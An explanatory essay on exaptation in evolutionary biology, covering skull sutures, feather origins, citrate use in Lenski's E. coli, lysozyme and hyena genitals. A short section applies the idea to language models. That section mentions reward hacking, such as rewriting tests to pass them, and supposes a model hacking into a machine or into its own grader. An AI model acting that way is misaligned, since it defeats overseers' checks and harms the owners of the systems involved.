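# Exaptation and the co-option of AI capabilities trained for one purpose

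## What is the difference between a trait's origin and its present use?

An exaptation is a trait that helps a living thing in a way that natural selection did not build it for. The palaeontologists Gould and Vrba (1982) proposed the word in *Exaptation* because biology had no name for such traits, although biologists had known of them since Darwin. The distinction between a trait's origin and its present use also matters for artificial intelligence. A model can learn a skill on harmless tasks and later use it to do harm, so the harm alone does not show how the skill arose.

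In *On the Origin of Species*, Darwin used the skull as an example. A newborn mammal's skull consists of separate plates of bone joined by sutures, seams that have not yet fused. The plates can shift and overlap during birth, which helps the head pass through the birth canal. Some naturalists had called the sutures a beautiful adaptation for birth. Darwin agreed that they help and might be indispensable, but he noted that young birds and reptiles have sutures too, and they "have only to escape from a broken egg". He inferred that the sutures arose from "the laws of growth" and that mammals took advantage of them afterwards.

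Part of Darwin's argument came from the anatomist Richard Owen. In an undated manuscript note, *The open suture in the skull of human infants*, Darwin tried out the same reasoning, put question marks after "Bird" and "Reptile", and reminded himself that Owen had dealt with the matter in a book of 1849. In another passage of the *Origin*, also on Darwin Online, he credited Owen with remarking that easier birth cannot explain why birds' skulls have the same construction.

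Darwin reasoned the same way about the vulture's bald head. People took it for an adaptation to feeding in rotting carcasses, but the male turkey, a clean feeder, is also bald. Darwin allowed that the usual explanation might still be true and asked only for caution. Similarly, the comparison with birds and reptiles is good evidence that sutures did not first evolve to aid birth, but selection may have altered them in mammals since then, for instance by delaying the age at which they close.

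### Two meanings of "adaptation"

Darwin proposed natural selection to explain why living things suit their surroundings so well. The members of a population differ, and offspring inherit some of the differences. When an inherited difference helps its bearers survive and breed, more of the next generation carry it. Darwin defined selection as the principle "by which each slight variation, if useful, is preserved". Over many generations these small gains can add up to an eye or a wing. A variation spreads because of what it did for the ancestors that carried it, not because of any use it might have later. Selection also produces by-products, traits that it did not favour but that arose as side effects of growth or of another trait.

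Biologists have used "adaptation" for the results of this process in two ways, and the sutures count as adaptations under only one of them.

In *The Scientific Study of Adaptation*, a chapter of his 1966 book on natural selection, Williams argued that a benefit alone is not evidence of adaptation. A biologist should attribute a useful result to physical laws, or to a lucky side effect of some unrelated adaptation, until there is clear evidence of a mechanism designed to produce it. By "design" he meant that the parts fit the task too closely for chance to explain, and he held that only selection could produce such a fit. His model example was the eye, which has transparent lenses, a dark membrane behind them at exactly the distance where an image forms, and a large nerve from the membrane to the brain. Under this rule, egg-laying can count as the purpose of a turtle's trip ashore, but suicide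 cannot count as the purpose of a lemming's plunge into the water. Earlier in the book, in a passage that Gould and Vrba quote, Williams reserved "adaptation" for a trait that owes its origin and perfection to "a long period of selection for effectiveness in this particular role", a definition that excludes sutures as adaptations for birth.

In *Sex and Death*, the philosophers Sterelny and Griffiths (1999) distinguish *adaptive* traits from *adaptations*. A trait is adaptive if it raises its bearer's fitness, meaning roughly its success in surviving and reproducing, relative to others. It is an adaptation if it exists because selection favoured it. The eye-blink reflex is an adaptation for protecting the eye, since it exists because it protected our ancestors' eyes. Unlike the sutures, a trait can also be an adaptation without still being adaptive. Williams pointed to the instinct to pick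 the sweetest fruit. Selection favoured it because it steered people towards ripe, nutritious food, but it now leads many people to eat more candy than fruit.

The zoologist Walter Bock defended the broader meaning from the 1960s onwards. Bock (2003), in *Ecological Aspects of the Evolutionary Processes*, defined an adaptation as any feature of an individual that statistically increases that individual's fitness relative to others in the population. The feature's origin makes no difference, he wrote, just as water is water whether it came from burning hydrogen in oxygen or from the breakdown of hydrogen peroxide. By this definition the sutures are a vital adaptation for birth.

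Bock accepted that traits have histories. About a tenth of New Zealand's trees share an unusual branching habit, and botanists had argued over whether it protects them from grazing by moas, which are extinct giant birds, or from extremes of climate. Bock thought the habit could be an adaptation to both. He considered which pressure first produced it to be a completely different question, one that biologists kept confusing with the question of what the habit is good for.

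His definition, based on current use, has a practical advantage, which Gould and Vrba acknowledged. A biologist can learn what a trait does now by observation and experiment, whereas the evidence of its origin may be lost. Either definition would work if everyone kept to it, but writers switched between them without noticing. Gould and Vrba cited a 1951 biological dictionary as an example. Its entry defined an adaptation as a characteristic that improves an organism's chances of surviving and leaving descendants, then added that natural selection "therefore tends to establish adaptations in a population". The definition concerns current usefulness, but the "therefore" turns it into a claim about origin and leaves no room for useful structures that selection did not build.

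### The scheme of 1982

Gould and Vrba kept the strict meaning for "adaptation" and gave the broad one a new name, "aptation", from the Latin *aptus*, fit. An ad-aptation has moved towards fitness for its role. An ex-aptation is fit by reason of a form that it already had. The step between the old state and the new use is co-option, the change by which an existing trait comes to serve a new use. Their scheme sorts useful traits by history:

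| Term | How the trait arose | How it came to its present use | Name for the useful thing it does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | Selection shaped it for the use it has now | Selection for that use | Function | The eye-blink reflex, which protects the eye |
| Exaptation from an earlier adaptation | Selection shaped it for a different use | Co-option | Effect | Feathers in flight, if they first served to keep an animal warm |
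| Exaptation from a by-product | Selection did not directly shape it for any use | Co-option | Effect | Skull sutures in the birth of mammals |
| Aptation | Any of these histories | Either route | Function or effect | All of these examples |

Gould and Vrba used "nonaptation" for what the table calls a "by-product". Their term is slightly wider and covers any feature that did not originate through the direct action of selection. They cared most about this source of exaptations. Biologists had long accepted that an organ with one use could gain another, but had paid much less attention to features that began with no use.

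The fourth column uses a distinction from Williams. A trait's function is what selection favoured it for doing, and an effect is anything else useful that it does. An earthworm's gut evolved to feed the worm, so that is its function. Its digestion also improves the soil, which is an effect. An effect can still be important, since skull sutures did not evolve to ease birth but a mammal might die at birth without them.

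The scheme covers only traits that are useful now, so it excludes an instinct that selection built but that has since become useless. Its labels apply to a trait *in a given use*, since one trait can be an adaptation for one thing and an exaptation for another. Gould and Vrba describe adaptations and exaptations as partly overlapping sets, because a trait rarely suits its new use perfectly at first. Selection then favours changes that make the trait better at that use, and these changes are called secondary adaptations. A complex organ usually combines adaptations, exaptations and secondary adaptations, which is one reason biologists still disagree about whether they need the word "exaptation".

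### The trouble with "preadaptation"

The older term "preadaptation" already covered part of this idea. In 1871 St George Mivart, a critic of Darwin, asked how selection could begin to build a complex organ when its first slight stages could not do the finished organ's work. Five per cent of a wing, for example, is not enough to fly with. Darwinians answered that the early stages had a different function, and they came to call such stages "preadaptations". Fitch (2017), in *Exaptation*, points out that Darwin had given change of function a central place in the *Origin* without naming it. The term that later writers chose suggested planning ahead.

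Gould and Vrba observed that textbooks had to apologise for the word "preadaptation" even as they taught it, and to assure students that nothing in evolution prepares for the future. One biologist wrote in 1975 that he could still set off "a wave of nausea" in some colleagues by using the word without explaining it. Some molecular biologists had made the mistake the textbooks warned against. They argued that the many repeated stretches of DNA in genomes exist because evolution needs spare material for later use. Gould and Vrba replied that a future use cannot cause a present fact, so the copies need some other explanation, even though they may turn out to be vitally important.

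They also objected on logical grounds. If an adaptation is a trait that selection built for its present use, then a trait cannot be any kind of adaptation, "pre-" or otherwise, to a job it has not started doing. They proposed "preaptation" for a trait that could serve a new use but does not yet do so, such as feathers on a running dinosaur before feathers were used for flight.

Gould and Vrba considered the older concept of preadaptation too narrow, even under a better name, because it covered only traits that had earlier been adaptations for something else. It excluded skull sutures, which on Darwin's account had not begun as adaptations. Gould and Vrba said they would not have written their paper if every exaptation had begun as an adaptation.

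### From organs to trained skills

The same reasoning applies to abilities. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, denied that it had produced the human brain. He argued that selection can produce traits only for immediate use, and that people in what he called savage societies had mental powers they did not use. According to Gould and Vrba, Darwin saw the mistake in this argument. Selection can shape a brain for one set of tasks, and an organ that complex can then do many others. Fitch gives the examples of reading and flying aeroplanes, both too recent for selection to have shaped the brain for them.

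A language model, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots and programming assistants, also acquires abilities on some tasks and then uses them on others. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts in two main stages.

In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict text. It assigns a probability to each word or piece of a word that might come next in a passage, and its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the one that did. A probability of one half gives a penalty of about 0.7, and one in a hundred gives about 4.6. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over a very large body of writing, which normally includes computer programs.

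*Post-training* is everything developers do to the model afterwards with examples, ratings or tasks. They may have it imitate good answers, and may also use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces an output, a scoring procedure grades it, and the parameters shift to make higher-scoring outputs more likely. The score can come from human raters, another model that imitates them, or an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly.

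Reinforcement learning is the part of training that most resembles natural selection, because behaviour that scores well becomes more common. The likeness is loose, since training adjusts one set of parameters rather than a population of organisms that breed and die, and people choose what to score. Their intentions affect the parameters only through the score. *Reward hacking* occurs when the score and the intentions diverge, and the model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. For example, a model scored on whether a program passes its tests may rewrite the tests, and training rewards this even though nobody wanted it.

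A model's *capability* is what it can do when it tries or when someone asks, while its *disposition* is what it tends to do in a given kind of situation. A model may be able to write a convincing fraudulent email but hardly ever write one, and training can change the tendency without much changing the ability. This distinction has no close counterpart in the skull example, because a suture does not flex on some occasions and stay rigid on others.

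Suppose developers use reinforcement learning to train a model to repair programs. The model reads the code, finds the fault, writes a correction, and gets a high score if the corrected program passes its tests. One common fault is copying user input into a fixed-size space in memory without checking its length, and the repair is to add the check. Later, while working on another task, the same model finds this fault in a program and sends it an overlong input, which spills into the neighbouring memory and gives the model control of the machine. The repair and the break-in require the same skill up to the point where the model finds the fault.

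When a model trained to repair software breaks into a machine, the skill may have come from the repair training, from programs and security manuals in the pretraining text, or from both. Why the model used the skill this way is a separate question. A user may have asked for the break-in, or the model may have been disposed to take the shortest route to a goal, regardless of who owned the machine in its way. It also matters whether training ever rewarded break-ins. If it never did, the break-in is a co-opted use of the skill, and the nearest biological parallel is an exaptation. But if the model had raised its score in an earlier exercise by breaking into the machine that did the grading, then training favoured break-ins as well as repairs, even though no developer intended this.

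## How does a trait come to serve a new use in living things?

Feathers are the usual example of a trait whose use changed. Gould and Vrba traced their history step by step to show how the new terms would apply, without asserting that the history was correct. Fossils found since then support part of the account but do not settle its first step. Feathers also changed a great deal as flight evolved, while some other traits took on a new use with little or no change.

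### Feathers before flight

*Archaeopteryx*, the earliest bird known in 1982, lived about 150 million years ago. Its breastbone, ribs and shoulder joint suggest that it could manage only the simplest flight, yet it had a full coat of feathers. Several palaeontologists concluded that feathers first evolved to keep a flightless ancestor warm. *Archaeopteryx* also had large feathers along its arms, arranged much as in a modern wing. The American palaeontologist John Ostrom suggested that these first grew large on a running predator, because a broader hand was better at catching insects. On this account, selection for flight came later and altered the skeleton, the feathers and the nervous control of the arms.

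On this account, feathers were an adaptation for warmth and then an exaptation for catching insects. Selection for catching insects enlarged the arm feathers, which later became an exaptation for flight. Gould and Vrba thought a change as great as the origin of flight probably could not have come from steady improvement at a single task.

They also said that finding "a small running dinosaur, ancestral to birds and clothed with feathers" would show that feathers came before flight, so early feathers would have to be exaptations for flight.

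In 1996 a Chinese farmer, Yumin Li, found the fossil of a wingless, chicken-sized dinosaur with fine, tufty strands along its back from head to tail. Ostrom had argued since the 1970s that birds descend from dinosaurs. *'He began to cry, and almost fell to the floor'* (Brusatte, 2026) describes his reaction when two colleagues showed him photographs of the fossil at a conference in New York that October.

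This animal, *Sinosauropteryx*, does not quite meet the test, because nobody can show that it was an ancestor of birds rather than a relative. Better evidence comes from the spread of feathers across the dinosaur family tree. Xu and Barrett (2025), in *The origin and early evolution of feathers*, reviewed that evidence for the theropods, the mostly meat-eating, two-legged dinosaurs from which birds descend. They describe four stages:

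| Stage | Form of the feather | Where it appears among theropods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A single unbranched filament | *Sciurumimus*, from the earliest branch of theropods with known feathers |
| 2 | A filament with branches | *Sinosauropteryx*, *Dilong* and other early relatives of the birdlike dinosaurs |
| 3 | A central shaft with flat vanes of equal width | The base of Pennaraptora, the group that contains birds and the dinosaurs most like them |
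| 4 | A central shaft with vanes of unequal width, as in a modern flight feather | The base of Paraves, a smaller group within Pennaraptora that also contains birds |

All four stages came before the first birds. Studies of how feathers grow in living birds suggest a similar order, with a filament first, then branches, then a shaft and vanes.

Most of the early feathered arms were also useless for flying. *The wings before the bird* compared them with the physical minimums for powered flight and for running up a slope with the help of flapping, and most of the non-avian dinosaurs fell short of both. *Caudipteryx*, for example, had arm feathers more than 10 centimetres long, which must have taken a lot of resources to grow, but their symmetrical vanes would have been unstable in moving air. The paper suggests that such feathers may have been used for display and brooding. Xu and Barrett allow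 that flight may have begun around the time that shafted feathers appeared, since long arms and changes in the brain appeared then too. It is therefore unclear how closely shafted feathers and flight were connected, but simple filaments are clearly older than either.

A more recent hypothesis is related to Ostrom's idea about insects. *Escape behaviors in prey and the evolution of pennaceous plumage in dinosaurs* proposes that dinosaurs spread their feathered arms and tails to startle hidden prey, then chased whatever fled. In an experiment, grasshoppers fled from a robotic dinosaur more often when it had feathered arms, especially if the feathers had contrasting patterns. This shows that such a display would work on living insects, but no fossil shows a dinosaur using it.

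The first use of feathers is harder to establish. Xu and Barrett consider insulation, camouflage and display the likeliest uses of simple filaments, and an animal could have used the same filaments for all three. *Sciurumimus* had a crest of feathers along its tail, which suggests signalling. Pterosaurs, flying reptiles related to dinosaurs, were covered in short filaments and provide similar evidence. *Pterosaur melanosomes support signalling functions for early feathers* argues for signalling from melanosomes, the tiny pigment-holding structures in cells. It also notes that the filaments grew densely over the body, as insulation would.

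Biologists disagree about whether the pterosaur filaments are feathers. If they are, feathers may go back about 245 million years, to a common ancestor of pterosaurs and dinosaurs. If pterosaurs evolved their filaments separately, true feathers may have arisen among theropods at least 40 million years later. Either way, feathers are an exaptation for flight, but biologists do not yet know what they were used for before.

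### A new behaviour

The wings of the black heron, an African bird, gained a second use without any obvious change of form. The heron flies with them as other herons do, but it also uses them to fish. It stands in shallow water and stretches its wings out and forward like an umbrella, and in their shade it can see the small fish it eats.

Because the habit seems to have a genetic basis, Gould and Vrba classed the posture, and the nervous control that produces it, as an adaptation for fishing. They classed the wing itself as an exaptation for giving shade, because selection had already built it for flight. Their evidence that the wing has not changed was a colleague's personal report that it does not seem to differ from the wings of closely related species that hunt in other ways. Detailed measurements might still reveal a small modification for shading.

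Some co-options require only a change in the environment, not a new behaviour. *Information Theory Can Help Quantify the Potential of New Phenotypes to Originate as Exaptations* (Wagner, 2020) gives the example of enzymes that protect bacteria from antibiotics. Such an enzyme may break down one antibiotic as its main reaction and several others as side reactions. The side reactions are no use to the bacterium until it meets one of those other drugs.

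### An old part in a new place

A gene usually carries the instructions for a protein, and nearby stretches of DNA determine which cells make it and when. A change in one of these control regions can put an old protein to work in a new place, even if the protein stays the same.

Crystallins, the proteins that allow the lens of the eye to bend light, are the standard example. Many derive from enzymes or from heat shock proteins, which help cells survive stress. Wagner points out that a protein can become a crystallin merely because the lens starts to make it. In the ancestor of one vertebrate crystallin gene, the control region included a short sequence of the kind that switches genes on in response to heat. Mutations turned that sequence into a binding site for Pax6, a protein that helps switch on the crystallin gene in the lens.

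Biologists reconstructed that history by comparing genes, but in the bacterium *Escherichia coli* they could follow a co-option as it happened. In 1988 Richard Lenski founded twelve populations from the same strain, and Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, reported that one of them had evolved a new ability. Every day, researchers move part of each population into fresh liquid containing a small amount of glucose, the bacteria's intended food. They also freeze samples at intervals so they can revive earlier generations and compare them with later ones.

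The liquid also contains about twelve molecules of citrate for every molecule of glucose. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* traces this ratio to a recipe from 1950. Citrate made penicillin more effective in a method for isolating certain mutants, and later laboratories kept the recipe even though they no longer needed so much citrate.

*E. coli* has a gene, *citT*, for a protein that can carry citrate across the cell's membrane. The bacterium uses this transporter when it grows without oxygen. When oxygen is present, the gene is normally silent, so the bacterium cannot take in citrate and feed on it.

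After about 31,000 generations, a few bacteria in one population began to grow weakly on citrate in the presence of oxygen. *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (Blount, Barrick and colleagues, 2012) compared the genomes of 29 bacterial clones from different stages of that population's history. All nine clones that could use citrate had at least two end-to-end copies of a 2,933-letter stretch of DNA containing the gene *citT*, and none of the others had this duplication. At the junction between the copies, the duplication placed one *citT* gene behind the promoter of a neighbouring gene, *rnk*. A promoter is the region where a cell starts to read a gene, and the *rnk* promoter is active when oxygen is present.

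The team tested this explanation in several ways:

- They attached genes that produce light to each control region. In oxygen, the original *citT* region gave no light above background and the *rnk* region gave plenty. The new combination gave weak bursts in two of the three strains they tried.
- They inserted the new combination into a bacterium from generation 32,000 that could not use citrate. It became a very weak citrate user and gained an advantage of about 1% over its parent.
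- They examined 13 descendants of a citrate user that had lost the ability. All of them had lost the extra copies.

Together these tests provide strong evidence that the duplication gave the bacteria the new ability. They also let biologists separate three facts that are hard to tell apart in feathers: the transporter was originally used for growth without oxygen, the duplication gave it a new use, and selection could favour that use only after the bacteria had it.

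The duplication was not enough by itself. The researchers had earlier restarted evolution from 270 clones taken at different points in the population's history. Only 13 of these produced citrate users, and all 13 came from generation 20,000 or later, so earlier mutations must have prepared the way. Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues (2020), in *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli in a novel citrate-only resource environment*, trace at least part of that preparation to improved use of acetate, a waste product the bacteria release as they feed on glucose. According to *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*, this change appears to have made access to citrate slightly beneficial instead of harmful.

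Even after 70,000 generations, none of the other eleven populations in Lenski's experiment had evolved the ability to use citrate. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* reports a much faster result. When its researchers gave *E. coli* citrate as the only source of carbon, citrate users appeared within 12 to 100 generations, through the same kind of duplication and promoter change. Lenski's bacteria always had glucose as well, so a weak citrate user gained very little. The long delay therefore probably reflects weak selection for the new use, as well as the difficulty of the genetic change.

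### A change to a spare copy

In the citrate case, copying a gene mattered because it gave the gene a new promoter. A copy can also change into a gene for a different protein while the original keeps its old function. Gould and Vrba illustrated this with a protein in milk.

In 1922 Alexander Fleming had a cold and added some of his nasal mucus to a culture of bacteria. A few days later, he found that something in the mucus was killing them. It was lysozyme, an enzyme that dissolves the cell walls of many bacteria. Biologists have since found it in most bodily secretions and in egg white. They also found that alpha-lactalbumin, a milk protein whose function nobody then knew, is so similar in structure to lysozyme that the two must share an ancestor.

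In the milk glands, alpha-lactalbumin attaches to a second protein, which then makes lactose, the sugar in milk. The second protein also occurs in the liver and other organs, where it helps build a different sugar compound. Alpha-lactalbumin probably arose when a mutation copied the gene for lysozyme, an enzyme that kills bacteria, and selection then changed one copy until its protein could control lactose production. Alpha-lactalbumin does not kill bacteria, and it is not an enzyme by itself.

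A single gene could not easily have made this change, because a mutation that improved it for milk might have ruined it as a defence against bacteria. With two copies, an animal could keep one making lysozyme while the other changed. The geneticist Susumu Ohno, whom Gould and Vrba quote, argued that evolution needs such spare copies to produce entirely new genes, because selection preserves the function of a gene that has no substitute.

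Gould and Vrba called alpha-lactalbumin an adaptation for making lactose, and human lysozyme an exaptation with respect to the same process. The second label is awkward, because lysozyme does not help to make milk. It would be clearer to apply the term exaptation to the structure that alpha-lactalbumin inherited from an enzyme that killed bacteria. The changes that suited it to making lactose are secondary adaptations. The protein that works with alpha-lactalbumin also took on a new use, but through contact with a new protein in the milk glands.

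### How many unused abilities come with a selected one?

Barve and Wagner (2013), in *A latent capacity for evolutionary innovation through exaptation in metabolic systems*, tried to measure how often traits have uses that selection never favoured, which a list of striking cases cannot show. They studied metabolism, the network of chemical reactions that turns food into the materials of a living cell, and asked whether a network that lets a cell live on one food usually lets it live on others too.

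Barve and Wagner used a computer model of *E. coli*'s metabolism, with 1,397 reactions, and a catalogue of 5,906 reactions known from living things. At each step, the program added a random reaction from the catalogue and removed another at random. If the removal left the network unable to sustain life on glucose, the program undid it and tried a different one. After 5,000 swaps, the network had little in common with *E. coli*'s. They repeated this until they had 500 networks that could sustain life on glucose but were otherwise random.

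To decide whether a network could live on a food, they used a method called flux balance analysis. It describes a network by an equation:

S v = 0

Here v lists the reaction rates, and S records how much of each substance each reaction makes or uses up. The equation requires the cell to use up each internal substance as fast as it makes it. The program then looks for rates that satisfy the equation and produce the most new cell material. The researchers counted a network as able to live on a food if it could make all 63 basic materials on their list with that food as its only source of carbon.

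They then tested each network on 49 other foods. Of the 500 networks, 96% could live on at least one of these foods, and the networks could live on 4.86 of them on average. The paper's summary states that living on glucose may bring the ability to live on "up to 44" others, but that figure counts every food that at least one of the 500 networks could use.

The number of other foods a network could use varied with the food it had to live on. Networks that had to live on acetate could use 9.75 others on average, but those that had to live on deoxyadenosine, a building block of DNA, could use only 0.1. Even networks that had to live on the same food differed in which others they could use.

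Many of these abilities exist because foods share chemical pathways. A network that breaks down glucose often makes another food along the way, so it can start from that food instead. For example, 77.2% of the glucose networks could also live on glucose-6-phosphate, which a single reaction makes from glucose. The others had a route that bypassed glucose-6-phosphate.

Barve and Wagner called the extra abilities potential exaptations because they were not yet in use. Their numbers depend heavily on how they built the networks. When they let the program add only reactions that connected to the rest of the network, the average for glucose rose from 4.86 to 20.6. They also assumed that every network could bring each food into the cell, which *E. coli* could not do with citrate. They gave reasons to think this assumption matters less than it might, such as that 84% of *E. coli*'s transporters can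 carry more than one substance. Even so, some of the model's abilities would probably need a further mutation before a real cell could use them. Researchers outside the study told Quanta Magazine (2013) that the work was a first step towards measuring how much exaptation contributes, at least in this one system.

Wagner later proposed a way to measure how much of a head start one trait gives to another. He applied it to short DNA sequences, each eight letters long, to which proteins attach in order to control genes. Let p(old) be the share of all possible sequences that bind one protein, p(new) the share that bind a second, and p(both) the share that bind both. The head start, in bits, is

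log₂ [ p(both) / ( p(old) × p(new) ) ]

A result of zero means the old use makes no difference, and a negative result means the old use makes the new one harder to reach. Each additional bit doubles how common the new use is among sequences with the old use, relative to all sequences. For two mouse proteins, SOX1 and SRY, the result is 4.62 bits, so a sequence that binds SOX1 is about 25 times as likely to bind SRY as a sequence picked at random. The two proteins belong to the same family, so a large overlap is unsurprising. Across all the pairs with any overlap, the results ranged from -5.8 to 7.5 bits.

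### Refinement after co-option

In the first bacteria that could use citrate, the transporter worked too weakly to have much practical effect. When Blount and colleagues recreated that early stage in 2012, the bacteria took more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out to start growing on citrate. In Lenski's experiment, researchers always moved the bacteria to fresh liquid long before then.

Further mutations then improved the ability. Later citrate users had more copies of *citT* behind the new promoter, and one clone had nine copies of the stretch of DNA that contains it. When the researchers gave a bacterium many copies, it switched quickly from glucose to citrate and grew about as well as a citrate user from generation 33,000. Around that generation, citrate users came to dominate the population, which grew to several times its earlier size. The extra copies are secondary adaptations,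 because selection favoured them for improving the new use.

Secondary adaptation does not always succeed. In 2020 Blount and colleagues reported on twelve populations of citrate-using bacteria that had lived for 2,500 generations with citrate as their only food. The populations grew faster and started growing sooner, but some clones did worse than their ancestors in the same liquid, and many cells died. The researchers concluded that the bacteria's physiology remained poorly suited to citrate.

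Flight feathers have had far longer to improve. In a modern flight feather, rows of thin barbs branch from the shaft, and smaller branches called barbules grow from each barb. Tiny hooklets on the barbules fasten neighbouring barbs into a continuous surface, which helps the feather keep its shape in moving air. The vane is also narrower on one side of the shaft than on the other.

These features did not all have to evolve together. IBTimes UK's *99-Million-Year-Old Feather Trapped in Amber Challenges Scientists' Understanding of Flight Evolution* reports a 2026 study of a feather with a modern outline but no hooklets. Its shaft was an open half-tube, which bent more easily in moving air than a solid shaft in computer simulations. The feather, probably from a dinosaur outside the bird lineage, shows that a feather could have a modern shape without the finer structure that helps in flight.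 It is tens of millions of years younger than *Archaeopteryx*, so it is not direct evidence of what the ancestors of birds were like.

A modern flight feather is therefore partly an exaptation and partly an adaptation. Its filaments and branches are exaptations for flight because they evolved before it. The unequal vanes and the hooklets are adaptations for flight to the extent that selection favoured them because they helped the animal fly. Wagner notes that such feathers are now better suited to flight than to keeping the body warm, which was probably their original use.

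## How do biologists tell an exaptation from an adaptation, and do they need the word?

To show that a trait is an exaptation, a biologist needs evidence that selection for its present use did not build it. Biologists could follow the citrate-eating bacteria generation by generation, but for most traits they have to infer the history. They ask whether the trait is older than its present use, whether related species have the trait without that use, whether the trait fits the earlier use or the present one better, and whether any of its details make sense only for the present use.

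### Evidence about origins

Fossils and family trees can show that a trait came before its present use, as they do for feathers and flight. Gould and Vrba gave bone as another example. Vertebrates needed bone to support them on land, but it evolved long before they moved there. In 1969 the palaeontologist Halstead suggested that early vertebrates stored phosphate in their skin as calcium phosphate, because active muscles need phosphate and the amount in the sea varies with the seasons. Bone replaced the cartilage of the internal skeleton only much later.

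If Halstead was right, the ability to make bone is an exaptation for supporting the body. Bone appeared before animals lived on land, so it can't have evolved for life there, but it may not have evolved for storage either. Other biologists had proposed that the earliest bone served as armour or helped animals cope with fresh water.

Darwin's argument about skull sutures relied on relatives that have the trait without the use. Biologists can sometimes make a similar comparison between the two sexes of one species. In 1979 Donald Symons proposed that the female orgasm is a by-product of a bodily design that women share with men, in whom selection favoured orgasm. *The female orgasm and the homology concept in evolutionary biology* sets out the objections, including Sarah Hrdy's argument that selection on males cannot explain the clitoris's own size, position and nerve supply. A shared origin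 therefore does not show whether selection later acted separately on the female organ.

A close fit between a trait and a task is evidence that selection built the trait for that task. *Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels* (Buss, Haselton and colleagues, 1998), following Williams, lists the signs of such a fit as complexity, economy, efficiency, reliability, precision and functionality. Each further detail that suits the task makes chance or a side effect a less likely explanation. Details that suit only an older use are evidence that the trait was co-opted. For example, feathers hold in heat, which does not help a bird fly.

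Some details of a trait make sense only for its new use, and these show that selection has altered the trait since its use changed. *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form* (Mayer, 2015) describes penguin flippers, which evolved from the wings of flying birds. The earliest known penguins already swam and could not fly, but their wings were less specialised than those of living penguins. Modern flippers have solid, sturdy, flattened bones with knife-like edges, all of which help in diving.

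Mayer contrasts the penguin with the kea, a New Zealand parrot that cuts through the skin of living sheep and feeds on them. Its hooked beak is an adaptation for foraging in the ground, plants and rotten logs. If selection had altered the beak for feeding on sheep, or had made the habit innate, biologists could call those changes secondary adaptations. Mayer thinks the kea may simply be a flexible bird with a suitable beak.

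A claim that a trait began as a by-product needs further evidence. Buss and colleagues argue that a researcher should normally identify the adaptation that produced the by-product and explain why the two go together. For example, bones are white because they contain a lot of calcium, which selection presumably favoured for strength, and people have navels because they once had umbilical cords. Researchers can sometimes test such claims by experiment, because removing the supposed cause should also remove its side effect. Biologists have tried this with the spotted hyena.

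### The spotted hyena

Female spotted hyenas are larger than males and dominate them. Their genitals look so much like a male's that Pliny and other ancient writers called the animals hermaphrodites, a claim Aristotle showed to be false. The clitoris is as large as a penis and can become erect, and the labia fuse into what looks like a scrotum. The female has no separate vaginal opening, so she urinates, mates and gives birth through the clitoris.

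In a 1972 book, the zoologist Hans Kruuk described how hyenas use these organs. Spotted hyenas live in clans but often wander alone in search of carrion, so they need a way to rejoin the group. When two meet, they stand side by side, facing in opposite directions, and each lifts its inside hind leg. They then sniff and lick each other's genitals for 10 to 15 seconds.

Kruuk suggested that a conspicuous organ kept the two animals together longer and so helped them renew their bond. He thought this advantage could have caused the female's genitals to evolve, and wrote that "it is impossible to think of any other purpose" for them.

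Gould and Vrba proposed that the male-like genitals of female hyenas had no purpose at first. The clitoris and the penis develop from the same tissue in the embryo, as do the labia and the scrotum. Androgens, a group of hormones that includes testosterone, make the clitoris grow and the labia fuse. Human girls whose enlarged adrenal glands produce a lot of androgen are born with genitals of this kind. Gould and Vrba suggested that selection favoured high androgen levels in female hyenas because they made the females large and dominant, that the male-like genitals were a by-product, and that hyenas later began to use them in greeting. If so, the genitals are an exaptation for the meeting ceremony.

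They had some evidence for this. In 1979 Racey and Skinner had measured androgens in the blood of spotted hyenas and found no difference between the sexes. Female fetuses had as much testosterone as adult females. In two other species of hyena, females had much less androgen than males, did not dominate them and did not have male-like genitals.

Gould and Vrba admitted that the same facts could fit the reverse history. Selection might have favoured prominent genitals for greeting and raised androgen levels to produce them, with size and dominance as side effects. They complained that Kruuk, in an otherwise exhaustive book, had not considered that the genitals might be a by-product.

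Later hormone measurements showed that adult female spotted hyenas do not normally have as much testosterone as males, contrary to what the 1979 result suggested. *Exceptional endocrine profiles characterise the meerkat* compares several mammals and reports that female spotted hyenas have raised testosterone only during pregnancy, when the placenta makes it from androstenedione, another androgen. Females have more androstenedione than males, which is very rare among mammals. Their young may therefore still be exposed to a great deal of testosterone as they develop.

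In *Effects of Prenatal Treatment with Antiandrogens on Luteinizing Hormone Secretion*, Place, Holekamp and colleagues (2002) found signs that high androgen levels before birth partly masculinize the female hyena's pituitary, a gland that helps control the ovaries, without harming ovulation. Androgens before birth can thus have side effects in females, as Gould and Vrba supposed, but this does not establish that the genitals are one of them.

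Christine Drea and her colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether androgens in the womb give female hyenas their male-like genitals. If they do, blocking the androgens should produce ordinary female genitals. The team fed anti-androgen drugs to pregnant hyenas and examined the reproductive organs of their offspring, as Duke Today's *Biologist Explores Strange Physiology Of The Hyena* (2002) describes.

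The drugs had feminizing effects, as the standard theory of sexual development would predict. But Drea, Weldele and colleagues (1998) concluded that the theory could not explain the basic structure of the female's genitals. They suggested that androgens may control only part of the development of the male's penis and scrotum, and of the corresponding organs in the female.

Cunha, Place and colleagues (2005), in *The Ontogeny of the Urogenital System of the Spotted Hyena*, studied fetuses from day 30 of pregnancy until birth. Some of the mothers had received two drugs, one that stops cells responding to androgens and one that stops the body converting testosterone into a more potent form. The clitoris and penis were already well developed by day 30 and looked alike from the outside throughout pregnancy. The team found that their overall size and shape did not depend on androgens, but some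 internal differences between males and females did.

These results count heavily against the by-product account in its original form. Androgens affect details of the female's genitals, but they do not seem to be the main reason for the large clitoris. Drugs may not block all of a hormone's action, so androgens could still contribute. The results also do not show that Kruuk was right. The genitals could be a by-product of some other developmental change, or selection could have favoured them through a mechanism that does not involve androgens.

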